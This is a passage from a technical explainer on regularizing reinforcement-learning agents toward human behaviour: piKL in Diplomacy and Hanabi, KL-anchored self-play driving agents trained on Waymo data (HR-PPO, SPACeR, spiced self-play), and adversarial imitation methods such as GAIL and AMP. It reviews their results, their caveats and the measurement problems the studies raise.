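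The method also treats each turn separately, so the search uses the same distribution for every player regardless of how that player has behaved so far. It treats a reliably strong opponent and a reliably weak one alike, as players whose strength might change at any moment.

### The Diplomacy tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games, with each agent playing 50 games against six humans at a time. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts and came from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. All players were anonymous, and the humans knew that each game included an AI agent but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour, not by results, to discourage collusion.

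The agents were DORA, BRBot and two versions of Diplodocus. BRBot learned the best response to the clone, which is equivalent to training with a λ of zero for itself and an almost infinite λ for everyone else. Diplodocus-High was trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. The ranking below covers the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games. The rating adjusts for the strength of the opposition and for the country each participant played.

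| Participant | Rank | Rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The margins are one standard error, so the tournament results cannot establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people or even BRBot. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge both points and conclude that Diplodocus played at least at expert level for this group. Two people had higher average scores, but one had played only one game and the other only two. The contractor running the tournament also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about five, which makes it much harder to attribute to chance.

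A high score shows that an agent can get along with people, but it doesn't show that the agent behaves like them. To test this, the researchers asked three expert players to judge 28 games each, seven per agent, without knowing which agent was which. Two found Diplodocus-High the most human-like and one chose Diplodocus-Low. All three would also have preferred a Diplodocus agent as an ally. They criticised BRBot for scattering offers of support without a plan, and DORA for picking needless fights. One remarked that DORA kept playing as if a neighbour wouldn't attack when it plainly would.

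The experts disagreed about much else, with one calling Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another calling it very weak. Two complained about how the agents handled alliances. Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, and Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance to players who had turned it down. Both habits might come from learning little about individual opponents, though they could have other causes. The experts compared the agents only with one another, so their answers do not show whether any agent could pass for a person.

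### Conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They use a limited supply of tokens to give hints about colour or number. They try to play five suits in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and a third wrong card reduces the score to zero. Because hints are scarce, experienced players rely on conventions about what a hint implies.

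Jacob and colleagues also tried piKL here. Search without a penalty predicted 25% of human moves, compared with 64% for the clone. piKL with λ = 2 predicted 62%, and two copies of it playing together averaged 21.6 points, compared with 8.8 for two copies of the clone.

The clone's score was so low partly because it drew each move at random from its probabilities. The people in its training data had averaged 15.9. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used an equally accurate clone that always played its most likely move, and it averaged 19.7. Random draws reproduce everyone's occasional mistakes and probably also mix different players' conventions within one game. Always choosing the most likely move removes many of the mistakes, along with the variety.

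Hu and colleagues then built an agent to play with people, in three steps. First, they had the clone search ahead with values of λ centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10, and trained a new model on the resulting 250,000 games. This model could imitate partners of different skill levels. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train an agent to cooperate with the model, with a light penalty of λ = 0.1 toward the clone. Finally, they had the agent search ahead during play with λ = 2, using the trained agent as the anchor rather than the clone. This search was meant to catch serious errors in unfamiliar positions without changing the agent's play elsewhere.

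They compared this agent, called piKL3, with a simpler one trained without a penalty to cooperate with the original clone. In the first experiment, 56 volunteers each played one game with piKL3, one with the simpler agent and one with a human expert. Each expert had played for more than 500 hours. Nobody knew who their partner was.

| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
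|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediates | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The overall figures include two newcomers. Both agents did better than the human experts when playing with the whole group, but the difference between the two agents was well within the margin of error. Experts did best with other experts. Hu and colleagues suggest that expert players have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which are uncommon in the training data because most experts play on other websites. The agents learned from all the games on one popular site over a certain period, so the human play they used as a reference was closer to that of a casual player.

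In the second experiment, experts played repeatedly with each agent and knew which one they had. With piKL3, they averaged 22.2 points over 113 games and reached the full 25 points in 32% of them. With the simpler agent, they averaged 21.2 points over 111 games and reached 25 in 23%. Both differences favour piKL3 but could be due to chance (p = 0.097 for the scores and p = 0.058 for the perfect games). Both agents used human data as a training partner, and piKL3 also used it as an anchor, so the experiment does not show how an agent trained without human data would have done. The researchers also had too few games to test the three steps separately.

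### Choosing λ

As in the invented game, the effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards. In Hanabi, where estimated values can range from −25 to 25, a λ of 10 or 20 predicted people best. In Diplomacy, where scores run from zero to one, a λ of 0.1 was already enough to match the clone.

Researchers try several penalty strengths and keep the one that works best, so the choice depends on what they measure. In Diplomacy, λ = 0.1 predicted people best, while λ = 0.001 scored highest. The choice also depends on who is being imitated. In chess, c = 5 gave the best predictions for players rated around 1100 and 1500, but c = 2 was best for those rated around 1900. Stronger players respond to smaller differences in value between moves, so modelling them requires a weaker penalty.

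Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on how much the penalty can weaken play in two-player zero-sum games. Once the algorithm has settled, neither player can gain more than λ · ln(1/p) by changing policy, where λ is the penalty's weight and p is the anchor's probability for its least likely action. If p is one in a million, the limit at λ = 0.001 is 0.014 on a scale from zero to one. At λ = 0.1 it is 1.4, which exceeds the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. The proof does not cover seven-player Diplomacy.

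Even a well-chosen λ can be wrong for particular positions, because the penalty accounts for how much better an order is but not for how easily a person could see that. Suppose λ is 0.01, and people choose one order 95% of the time and another 5%. If the rarer order is better by 0.1, the agent plays it 99.9% of the time, so the penalty is too loose if the advantage is a trick that most people miss. If the rarer order is better by only 0.001, the agent plays it 5.5% of the time, which is too tight for modelling an expert who knows the difference and would always choose the better order.

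Bakhtin and colleagues made a manual exception for the first turn of a game, drawing the λs from higher values, between 0.01 and about 0.3, and having the agent play at 0.01 instead of 0.0001. At 0.0001, an estimated advantage of 0.001 multiplies the human odds by about 22,000, so the agent would nearly always choose whichever opening its value network rated slightly higher. With the higher values, its openings were more varied and closer to those of people.

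Hu and colleagues propose adapting the penalty to each partner over repeated games. An agent could then learn which partners play by the expert conventions. It would need to learn this from relatively few games, whereas their original clone had about 235,000.

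## Anchoring self-taught driving agents to human driving data

Drivers rarely meet the same stranger twice, so a driving agent can't learn each driver's habits over repeated encounters and needs to know the common conventions before it sets off. Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky tried to teach these conventions with Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO), introduced in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. The method trains simulated cars in self-play and penalises them for departing from recorded human driving. Chang and colleagues followed in 2025 with SPACeR. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues published "spiced self-play", named after the idea that a little human data, like spice in a stew, can have a large effect.

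All three methods use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of about 500,000 nine-second traffic scenes that Waymo's cars recorded on real roads.

| | HR-PPO | SPACeR | Spiced self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Clone of 30 minutes of driving | Traffic model trained on about 500,000 scenes | Clone of 30 minutes of driving |
| Penalty | Forward KL | Reverse KL, plus a reward for likely human actions | Forward KL |
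| Simulated steps | 140 million | 1 billion | 20 billion |
| Main result | Collisions with replayed traffic fell from 27.3% to 14.7% | Realism score rose from 0.710 to 0.741 | At-fault collisions with replayed traffic fell from 2.1% to 0.6–0.7% |

### Half an hour of driving as an anchor

Cornelisse and Vinitsky cloned their anchor from 200 scenes, totalling 30 minutes of driving. They then trained simulated cars on the same scenes with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A car earned one point for getting within two metres of where its real counterpart was at the end of the scene. If it crashed or left the road, the simulator removed it and it earned nothing. The researchers gave no reward for keeping a safe distance or following the rules of the road, because they wanted such habits to come from the penalty.

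Plain PPO, without the penalty, learned to drive well among copies of itself. Its cars reached their goals 93% of the time on the training scenes and collided 4% of the time, and HR-PPO did about as well. The researchers then let the agent control one car while every other vehicle replayed its recorded movements. On 10,000 unfamiliar scenes, the plain PPO cars collided 27.3% of the time and the HR-PPO cars 14.7%. The anchor alone collided about as often as HR-PPO, but it reached its goal only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for HR-PPO.

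The gap was widest where cars had to interact. About 73% of the recorded vehicles in the training scenes never crossed another vehicle's path. Where paths did cross, the plain PPO cars collided 40% to 65% of the time. The HR-PPO cars collided only 5 to 8 percentage points more often than among copies of themselves. After watching 50 scenes, the researchers concluded that HR-PPO cars kept more distance from other vehicles and drove more like the recorded vehicles.

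The penalty brought no clear benefit when cars drove with copies of themselves. The researchers repeated the training ten times on a smaller set of 50 scenes, and the HR-PPO cars had an average collision rate of 5.0%, compared with 3.3% for cars trained without the penalty. Those rates apparently come from cars driving among their own copies. This fits the pattern in Diplomacy, where agents that had drifted away from human conventions still understood each other.

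The agents also picked up some of the anchor's faults. HR-PPO cars left the road in 9.3% of the test cases with replayed traffic, compared with 7.0% for plain PPO, and a stronger penalty made this worse. This was partly due to flaws in the recorded data. When the researchers converted recorded driving into the simulator's controls and replayed it, randomly chosen vehicles left the road 12% of the time. HR-PPO cars did better, so they had learned to ignore many of the bad examples.

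### How the Waymo realism score works

Collision rates are a poor measure of whether a car drives like a person, so Chang and colleagues judged SPACeR mainly by its score on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for simulated traffic.

For each scene, the agent produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For each feature, such as speed, acceleration or distance to the nearest object, the scorer uses the spread of these versions to estimate how probable the real vehicle's behaviour was. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities over time, converts the result back into a number between zero and one, and averages over vehicles. Nine such numbers, covering movement, interaction with others and position on the road, make up the overall score.

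The score resembles forward KL, because it falls when people do something the agent rarely does. An agent that always drives in one normal way therefore scores lower whenever a real driver chose another. However, the scorer compares features moment by moment, so a car that switched between cautious and aggressive driving might score as well as a mixture of drivers who each kept to one style.

Chang and colleagues found cases where the score was misleading. In one scene the recorded driver turned into a car park, while the SPACeR car drove straight on without crossing a kerb. The simulated car got a low mark for its position on the road, although it had done nothing wrong. Elsewhere, sensor errors made recorded vehicles appear to collide, so simulated cars that drove safely lost marks for not colliding.

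### SPACeR's stronger anchor

SPACeR's anchor is a traffic model that predicts the movements of every road user in a scene. It has 3.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and takes the whole scene as input. The agent has about 65,000 parameters and receives information only from within 50 metres. The anchor can therefore guide the agent during training with information the agent lacks. After training, the agent drives without the anchor, so the simulator can run about 212 scenes a second, compared with 22.5 for the large traffic models.

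The agent pays a reverse-KL penalty and also earns a reward of ln τ(a) for each action it takes, where τ(a) is the anchor's probability for that action. If α is the weight of this reward and β the weight of the penalty, the best policy for a single decision is

π(a) ∝ τ(a)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(a)/β).

Without the extra reward, α is zero and the formula is the same as in the invented game. The extra reward makes the agent favor common actions more strongly than people do. When α equals β, the agent squares the human probabilities before rescaling them. If people keep their lane nine times in ten and change lanes once in ten, and both choices are worth the same, the agent will change lanes only about once in 82 decisions.

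Consistent with the formula, the KL penalty accounted for nearly all of SPACeR's gain in realism in the experiments. When Chang and colleagues used the reward for likely actions without the KL penalty, the variety in the agent's choices fell steadily during training, and its realism score was 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 it got with no human data. With the KL penalty instead, it scored 0.73. Dropping the reward for reaching the goal raised this to 0.74, and then adding the reward for likely actions made no measurable difference.

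Dropping the goal reward also removes the cars' incentive to hurry. A strong enough anchor can steer a car toward where people would go next, so the car may not need a goal. Spiced self-play has a weaker anchor and still uses a goal.

In the main comparison, SPACeR scored 0.741, plain self-play 0.710, and the researchers' own version of HR-PPO 0.716. The best traffic model, trained purely by imitation, scored 0.766 but collided and left the road more often than SPACeR.

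A simple clone is probably a better anchor than HR-PPO's small gain suggests. Chang and colleagues gave HR-PPO a penalty weight of only 0.01 because larger weights made its training unstable, whereas their own anchor worked at weights of up to 1. In the original HR-PPO controls, they also had to keep the clone's probabilities from falling below 10⁻²⁰, which limited the reverse-KL penalty to about 46 nats for any action.

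This comparison also offers some evidence on whether the choice between reverse and forward KL matters. Chang and colleagues first ran their version of HR-PPO with reverse KL, then with forward KL, and reported whichever did better. They say the change did not affect their main conclusions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) gives a practical reason to prefer forward KL. Forward KL keeps the agent from abandoning actions that are common in the city where the anchor learned to drive, but allows new ones when another city's roads require them.

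### Spiced self-play

Cornelisse and colleagues returned to a small clone and a forward-KL penalty, and ran self-play for about 140 times as long as HR-PPO had. Their cars trained for 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Unlike HR-PPO's reward, theirs subtracts a point for colliding or leaving the road. The forward-KL penalty's weight of 0.075 is small compared with the weights in the invented game, but the penalty applies ten times a second, while the reward for reaching the goal comes only once.

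In the main test, the agent controlled one car among replayed traffic in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent's car was moving toward it. The table compares the agent with one trained by self-play without an anchor and with a traffic model trained by imitation on the full data set of 52 days of driving.

| | Self-play, no anchor | Self-play, 30-minute anchor | Imitation, 52 days |
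|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.6–0.7% | 1.6% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |
| Average length of a trip | 38 steps | 64 steps | – |
| Mean change of speed in a crash | 2.10 m/s | 1.78 m/s | – |
| Largest change of speed in a crash | 14.80 m/s | 7.36 m/s | – |

When the imitation model controlled every car, 6% of the cars collided, compared with less than 1.5% for the anchored agent. Cars without an anchor were the least realistic and had the most at-fault collisions with replayed traffic. Moving closer to human driving therefore made self-taught cars safer up to a point, but the driver that matched the logs most closely was not the safest.

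Part of the reason is that recordings of good driving contain few mistakes to learn from. An imitating car that drifts slightly off course enters a position that no recorded driver reached, and may drift further. Rowe and colleagues compared two versions of a driving system by starting each near the edge of a road. The imitation version did not steer enough and ran off the road, while the version trained in self-play slowed down and returned to its lane. Self-play cars often get into such positions, especially early in training, so they learn to get out of them.

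The anchored cars' crashes were probably also less severe, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Injury risk rises substantially when a crash changes a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, or 6.7 metres per second. Cornelisse and colleagues report that 23.3% of the unanchored cars' crashes exceeded this threshold, compared with 2.0% for the anchored cars. With only 62 at-fault crashes to analyse, 2.0% is about one crash. The unanchored figures are also inconsistent. The shares reported at different speeds imply a mean change of at least 2.5 metres per second, but the reported mean is 2.10.

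The anchor slowed the cars, but they still reached their goals sooner than people did. Each goal is the place a recorded driver had reached by the end of a nine-second scene, so people generally took close to 90 steps to get there, while the anchored cars averaged 64. This may be partly because forward KL tolerates rare but well-rewarded behaviour. The anchor mostly corrected the cars' pace. It reduced the average difference between their positions along the road and the recorded drivers' from 13.3 metres to 5.6, and the sideways difference from 2.4 metres to 1.3.

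### How much human data an anchor needs

A clone that drives poorly can still be a useful anchor. In a scene with replayed traffic, the 30-minute clone reached its goal without an accident only 37% of the time. The agent trained with that clone as its anchor did so 93% of the time, even in a set of especially difficult scenes. The reward for arriving safely corrects many of the clone's mistakes, so the clone is mainly needed to show which of several safe actions a person would choose.

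SPACeR gave a similar result with a much larger anchor. When Chang and colleagues shrank the traffic model until its realism score fell to 0.636, the agent trained with it still scored 0.732.

The table shows that imitation alone needs far more data. The last column includes all collisions, regardless of fault, in the 200 test scenes where the most paths crossed.

| Human driving | Clone alone: trips without an accident | Imitation model: at-fault collisions | Anchored self-play: all collisions in difficult scenes |
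|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.7% |
| 10 minutes | 24% | 25.0% | 6.9% |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 12.5% | 6.0% |
| 3 hours | 54% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| 30 hours | 67% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Cornelisse and colleagues found that on ordinary scenes, 30 hours of driving data gave results similar to 30 minutes, with no improvement in the realism score. The extra data does appear to have helped in difficult scenes. Situations where several cars have to negotiate are rare, so half an hour of driving may contain only a handful.

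Ten minutes of human driving data was too little on ordinary scenes, where cars with a ten-minute anchor collided in 3.9% of cases, counting all collisions, compared with 2.7% for cars with no anchor. The ten-minute clone predicted recorded actions much less accurately than the 30-minute one, so the penalty may have pulled the cars toward actions that no driver would have taken. The same anchor did reduce collisions in the difficult scenes. Anchors also raised the rate at which cars left the road from 0.6% to between 1.1% and 1.4%, a drawback HR-PPO shared.

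The 30-minute figure covers only the driving that the clone copied. The cars also trained in up to 50,000 scenes, which total 125 hours of recorded traffic. Each scene had a real road layout, with starting points and goals taken from real vehicles. The scenes mattered more than the anchor did. With the same 30-minute anchor, at-fault collisions fell from 14% with ten training scenes to 0.7% with 50,000. Half an hour of driving was enough to supply a style only when the cars also had many varied scenes to practise in.

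### Caps on motion and a penalty on style

Spiced self-play also has hard caps. In one step, a car can move at most 3.5 metres forward or back (126 km/h) and 0.1 metres sideways, and it can turn at most 30 degrees. Cornelisse and colleagues chose these limits after examining nearly 11 million steps of recorded driving. Almost none of the recorded forward or sideways movements exceeded them, and only 0.71% of the turns did.

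Two further caps rule out motion that the ranges would allow. A car cannot speed up or brake at more than 8 metres per second squared, and it cannot move sideways by more than about 0.84 times the distance it moves forward. Without the second cap, a car could slide sideways into a parking space.

These caps are very loose. A car accelerating at the limit would reach 100 km/h from rest in 3.5 seconds, and one turning at the limit would complete a circle in 1.2 seconds. People hardly ever drive like that. The unanchored cars had the same caps but drove much faster than the anchored ones. Since the penalty was the only difference in their training, it must account for the difference in speed.

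The caps still matter, because a forward-KL penalty does little to stop an agent from adding an action that people never take. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) had already trained cars with no anchor, under "semi-realistic limits on human perception and control". After a day of self-play on a single graphics card, the cars could complete nearly all of their training scenes. Such limits and a simple reward are enough to produce a car that reaches its destination, but they give it no reason to yield or leave a comfortable gap. The anchored cars did both more often than the unanchored ones.

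A cap that is tight enough to impose a normal driving style will also forbid some of the things good drivers do. HR-PPO's cap of 4 metres per second squared is about half of the braking that the UN's model driver uses in an emergency, and its controls offer only 21 levels of acceleration and 31 steering angles. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the recorded driving of Waymo's own cars through these controls, the cars reached their goals only 78% of the time and left the road 9% of the time. The finer controls in spiced self-play reproduced the recorded routes to within about 10 centimetres on average.

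The caps and the penalty have to be compatible. Before training the clone, Cornelisse and colleagues moved any recorded action outside the permitted ranges to the nearest permitted value. Otherwise the clone might have favoured actions that the agent could not take, which would have made the penalty infinite. The simulator applies the acceleration cap only after the agent has chosen an action, so the penalty measures the agent's choice even when the cap changes what the car does.

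SPACeR derives its hard caps from human driving data. Its agent can only choose from 200 short movements, each lasting a fifth of a second, which the researchers obtained by clustering recorded movements. The agent can still combine ordinary movements into an odd journey, such as stopping and starting on a clear motorway, but the penalty discourages this.

### Whose driving the anchor copies

The anchor in spiced self-play learned only from the Waymo vehicle in each scene, which an expert drove manually. Cornelisse and colleagues left out the other motorists partly because the sensors recorded them less accurately and partly because there was no guarantee of how well they drove. HR-PPO's anchor also learned only from the Waymo vehicle, mainly because it was recorded better.

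The reference human is therefore a professional at work in a car full of recording equipment. This driver is probably more careful than most drivers nearby, and closer to the careful and competent driver described in legal standards than to an average motorist. That seems a sensible choice for a car that will share the road with people.

It is a worse choice for simulated traffic used to test automated cars, which should include impatient and inattentive drivers. SPACeR's anchor predicts the behavior of every road user, so it can in principle reflect a wider range of drivers.

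The clones' training narrows the range further. Each exact traffic situation occurs only once in the data, with one driver's response, so a clone has little evidence that another driver would have acted differently. The HR-PPO clone's predictions were very confident, with an average entropy of 0.10 nats on its training data, about the same as for a choice that goes one way 98% of the time. Treating all 651 combinations of acceleration and steering as equally likely would give 6.48 nats. Penalizing the agent for departing from such a clone pulls it toward one response in each situation.

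Neither clone receives information about who is driving, so each can only mix the experts' habits, like the cloned driver at a series of junctions. In spiced self-play, every car also follows the same trained policy, with the same penalty weight and rewards. The software allows the weight and rewards to vary between cars, which might have produced some cautious drivers and some hasty ones, but the researchers kept them fixed.

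The realism score compares agents with a different set of human drivers. It can assess many vehicles in a scene, including those driven by ordinary motorists, so an agent that copied Waymo's expert drivers perfectly could still score lower for driving better than those motorists. This may be one reason why extra expert driving data did not raise the score, although Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the clone limited it.

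Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, defines human-like driving as "blending in", meaning that a car's behaviour is statistically consistent with that of human drivers. By that definition, whether a car's driving is human-like depends on which drivers are nearby. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* addresses one case of this, a move to a new city, by keeping the agent anchored to human driving data from one city while it practises on another city's roads. The agent can adapt to the new layout, but it has no examples of how local people drive.

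### Traffic that cannot react

No human drove alongside any of these agents. In the main tests, the surrounding vehicles replayed their recorded movements regardless of what the agent did. A replayed car will not brake if the agent pulls out in front of it, or take advantage if the agent hesitates. Some collisions were practically unavoidable because a replayed car cut abruptly into the agent's lane. The rule for deciding fault excludes cases where a replayed car hit the agent from behind, but it cannot show how a real driver would have responded.

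A low collision rate in replayed traffic can come partly from learning to avoid vehicles that never react. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents against replayed traffic instead of in self-play. These agents caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of replayed scenes, fewer than the self-play cars did. When they drove among copies of themselves, the rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

Cornelisse and colleagues also filled the 200 difficult scenes with cars that follow a simple formula for keeping their distance from the vehicle ahead. These cars react, though not in every way a person would. The at-fault collision rate was 2.8% with the 30-minute anchor and 3.8% without one, compared with 2.6% and 4.9% in the same scenes with replayed traffic. The anchor seems to help in both kinds of traffic, but less when the other cars can brake.

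The advantage over imitation also shrank in these scenes. In Cornelisse and colleagues' figures, the 52-day imitation model caused collisions in 2.7% of the replayed scenes, almost the same as the 30-minute anchor's 2.6%, although they write that their agents stayed ahead by the same margins. The imitation model was still far worse at completing its trips. It finished 43% of them without an accident, compared with 93% for the 30-minute anchor.

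Chang and colleagues proposed SPACeR as a better source of traffic for testing other driving systems. They tested about 40 such systems in replayed traffic, in traffic from the best imitation model and in SPACeR traffic. The scores in SPACeR traffic agreed least with the replay scores. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that SPACeR's cars react more realistically, and their videos show SPACeR cars yielding early and smoothly where HR-PPO cars braked at the last moment. But traffic that reacted unrealistically would also lower the agreement with replays, so the result doesn't show whether people would react as SPACeR cars do. In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggested a more direct test, in which people would drive alongside the agents in virtual reality.

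## Adversarial imitation and a fixed closeness target in race driving

The KL penalties in the road-driving studies compare an agent with a cloned driver one decision at a time. Adversarial imitation replaces the clone with a discriminator, a model that scores how human the agent's behaviour looks. Researchers have used the method mostly to make simulated bodies and robots move naturally. In 2026 a group that included Porsche researchers tested it on race cars against their own method, which sets a minimum closeness to human driving.

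### Training against a discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the method, usually called GAIL. It is based on a technique from image generation in which one network produces pictures and another, the discriminator, learns to pick out the fakes. Training alternates between two steps. First, the agent acts in a simulator, and the discriminator learns from a mixture of the agent's and the demonstrators' actions to estimate D, the probability that a given action in a given situation came from a demonstrator. Then the agent trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of −ln(1 − D) for each action.

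If the discriminator is as accurate as possible and sees as many human examples as agent examples, D equals h/(h + g), where h is how often people do something and g is how often the agent does it. The reward is then ln(1 + h/g). In the invented game, an agent that split its bursts evenly between 300 and 600 actions a minute would earn 0.64 for each burst at 300 and only 0.01 for each at 600, a speed people rarely reach. If it moved entirely to 300, the reward there would fall to 0.37, because it would be playing at that speed much more often than people do. Once the agent matches the human distribution exactly, every speed earns ln 2, or 0.69, so changing speeds gains it nothing.

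With a fixed reward for common actions, the agent would play 300 in every burst. In *Convex Markov Games*, Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025) count imitation among the goals that cannot be written as a sum of separate rewards for each step. The discriminator therefore has to keep learning as the agent changes.

Ho and Ermon show that the ideal version of this training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with an optional bonus for varied actions. This divergence is the sum of the KL divergences of the human and agent distributions from their average, and it cannot exceed 2 ln 2, about 1.4 nats. An agent that copied people in 95% of bursts and played an impossible 700 in the rest would have a divergence of only 0.035 nats, whereas its reverse KL would be infinite. Adversarial imitation therefore discourages impossible behaviour but does not rule it out, so it may still need hard caps.

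### Matching each action can still go wrong

Suppose a cloned driver makes ten decisions a second and chooses as a person would in 99% of them. The other 1% take it off the path people drive, and the recordings it learned from don't show how to get back. Within ten seconds it has a 63% chance of leaving the path, and on average it spends 37% of that time in positions no recorded driver reached. A test on the recorded situations would still put its accuracy at 99%.

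A policy's occupancy measure describes how often it visits each situation and takes each action there over whole episodes, usually giving less weight to later steps. Over a third of this clone's occupancy measure lies where there is no human data. A discriminator is trained on the positions the agent reaches, so it quickly learns to classify these as not human. The agent then gets almost no reward there, and reinforcement learning teaches it to avoid the earlier mistakes that led there. A KL penalty can also apply in such positions, but it depends on the clone's prediction of what a person would do in them.

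A perfect clone would not have this problem. Ho and Ermon explain that each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so an agent that exactly matched every human action probability would also match the occupancy measure. The two approaches differ because real clones make errors, and even small ones can accumulate.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrations came from programs trained by reinforcement learning, not from people. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrators with every amount of data the researchers tried, while cloning never got above 60% of their performance. Cloning needed less data on a simple reaching task. GAIL also needs a lot of practice, about as many steps in the simulator as the demonstrators had needed to learn the task from its reward.

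Matching occupancy measures does not rule out the blended driver, who brakes early at one junction and late at the next. If how a car brakes at one junction does not affect the next, this driver has the same occupancy measure as a population split evenly between early and late brakers. A discriminator could distinguish the two only if its input covered several junctions. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) reports that discriminators for movement typically use windows of two to eight frames, which is far too short to cover several junctions.

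### Adding a task

GAIL only imitates, but *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), short for adversarial motion priors, adds a task. A designer can use a simple reward to specify what a simulated character should do and recordings to specify how it should move. The recordings contain an actor's poses but not the forces that produced them, so the discriminator evaluates the change from one pose to the next rather than actions.

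AMP's discriminator learns to give recorded movements a score of 1 and the character's movements a score of −1. The style reward is 1 − ¼(score − 1)², with a minimum of zero, so scores of 1, 0 and −1 give rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0. The character's total reward is half its task reward plus half its style reward. An unnatural movement can therefore reduce the total by at most 0.5 per step, and a large enough gain on the task can outweigh that.

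In one task, the character had to move in a given direction at between 1 and 5 metres per second. Trained with about seven minutes of clips of eight people walking, jogging and running, it walked at low speeds, jogged at about 2.5 metres per second and ran at about 4.5, although nobody had specified when it should change gait. It achieved 90% of the maximum task reward. When trained with only walking clips, it never ran and achieved 46%. The movement data restricted what the character could do much as a cap would, but no designer had to choose a number.

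The character also learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although each clip showed only walking or only punching. Combining movements this way is useful in animation, but it shows that a character can pass the discriminator's test while doing something no one in the recordings did.

The test depends on which inputs the discriminator receives. When Peng and colleagues removed speeds from them, a character that was supposed to roll could end up holding a fixed pose on the ground. Even with speeds included, a character sometimes failed to learn a front flip and instead shuffled forwards to avoid falling.

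### Mode collapse

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that AMP is prone to mode collapse. Given a large and varied set of clips, the agent tends to imitate a few and ignore the rest, including some that might suit the task better.

An ideal discriminator should prevent this. If half the drivers brake early and half late, and the agent always brakes early, then early braking earns it 0.41 and late braking would earn much more. But the agent has to try late braking to get that reward. If every style in between looks unnatural or causes a crash, small changes to its policy lower its reward, and it may never learn to brake late. The front flip probably failed for a similar reason.

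A task reward can also remove variety even when training succeeds. A racing agent rewarded for speed has an incentive to copy only the fastest of several human styles. Similarly, the agent in the invented game abandoned the slower speeds when the KL penalty was weak.

The usual remedy is to give the policy an extra input that sets its driving style. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) drew a random code at the start of each episode and kept it fixed until the end. They trained another network to predict the code from the agent's behaviour, and rewarded the agent when the prediction was right, because it could otherwise have ignored the code. In a simple test, unlabelled demonstrations traced three kinds of circle. A clone drifted off course, GAIL traced something like an average circle, and InfoGAIL learned all three.

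Because the code stays fixed for a whole episode, the agent keeps to one style, which solves the blended-driver problem. But *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that a simulated car often has to replace a real driver partway through a recording, and a randomly drawn code may not match how that driver was driving. *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (2017) addresses this by working out the code from the driver's behaviour just before the agent takes over. In simulated driving, this recovered lasting styles better than InfoGAIL did, although the tests assumed that all styles were equally common.

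Robot researchers more often choose the styles themselves. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) gives the discriminator a code for the type of movement, such as walking or jumping, so the robot gets no reward for walking well when it should jump. *T-GMP* (2026) instead gives the discriminator the shape of the ground. *SkillX* (2026), on robot football, and *Push the Limit* (2026), on sprinting and sharp cornering, both train a separate discriminator for each skill.

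Labels preserve only the differences that someone has labelled. Li, Hutter and Krause observe that labels confine mode collapse to within each category. A robot trained with separate discriminators for walking and running will keep both gaits, but it may still learn only one person's walk.

These robots also need careful tuning. *Push the Limit* gives style a weight of only 0.2, against 0.8 for the task and other terms, so that style does not override speed. The style reward also had to stay at or above zero, because otherwise the robot learned to end its episodes early to avoid accumulating penalties.

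### A minimum imitation score for race cars

In *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026) wanted a simulated racing driver for testing cars. Race engineers adjust a car's suspension, aerodynamics and other settings, and a professional driver tries each version in a simulator. A program could drive many more laps, but it would be of little use if it went fast by exploiting simulator quirks that no professional would exploit.

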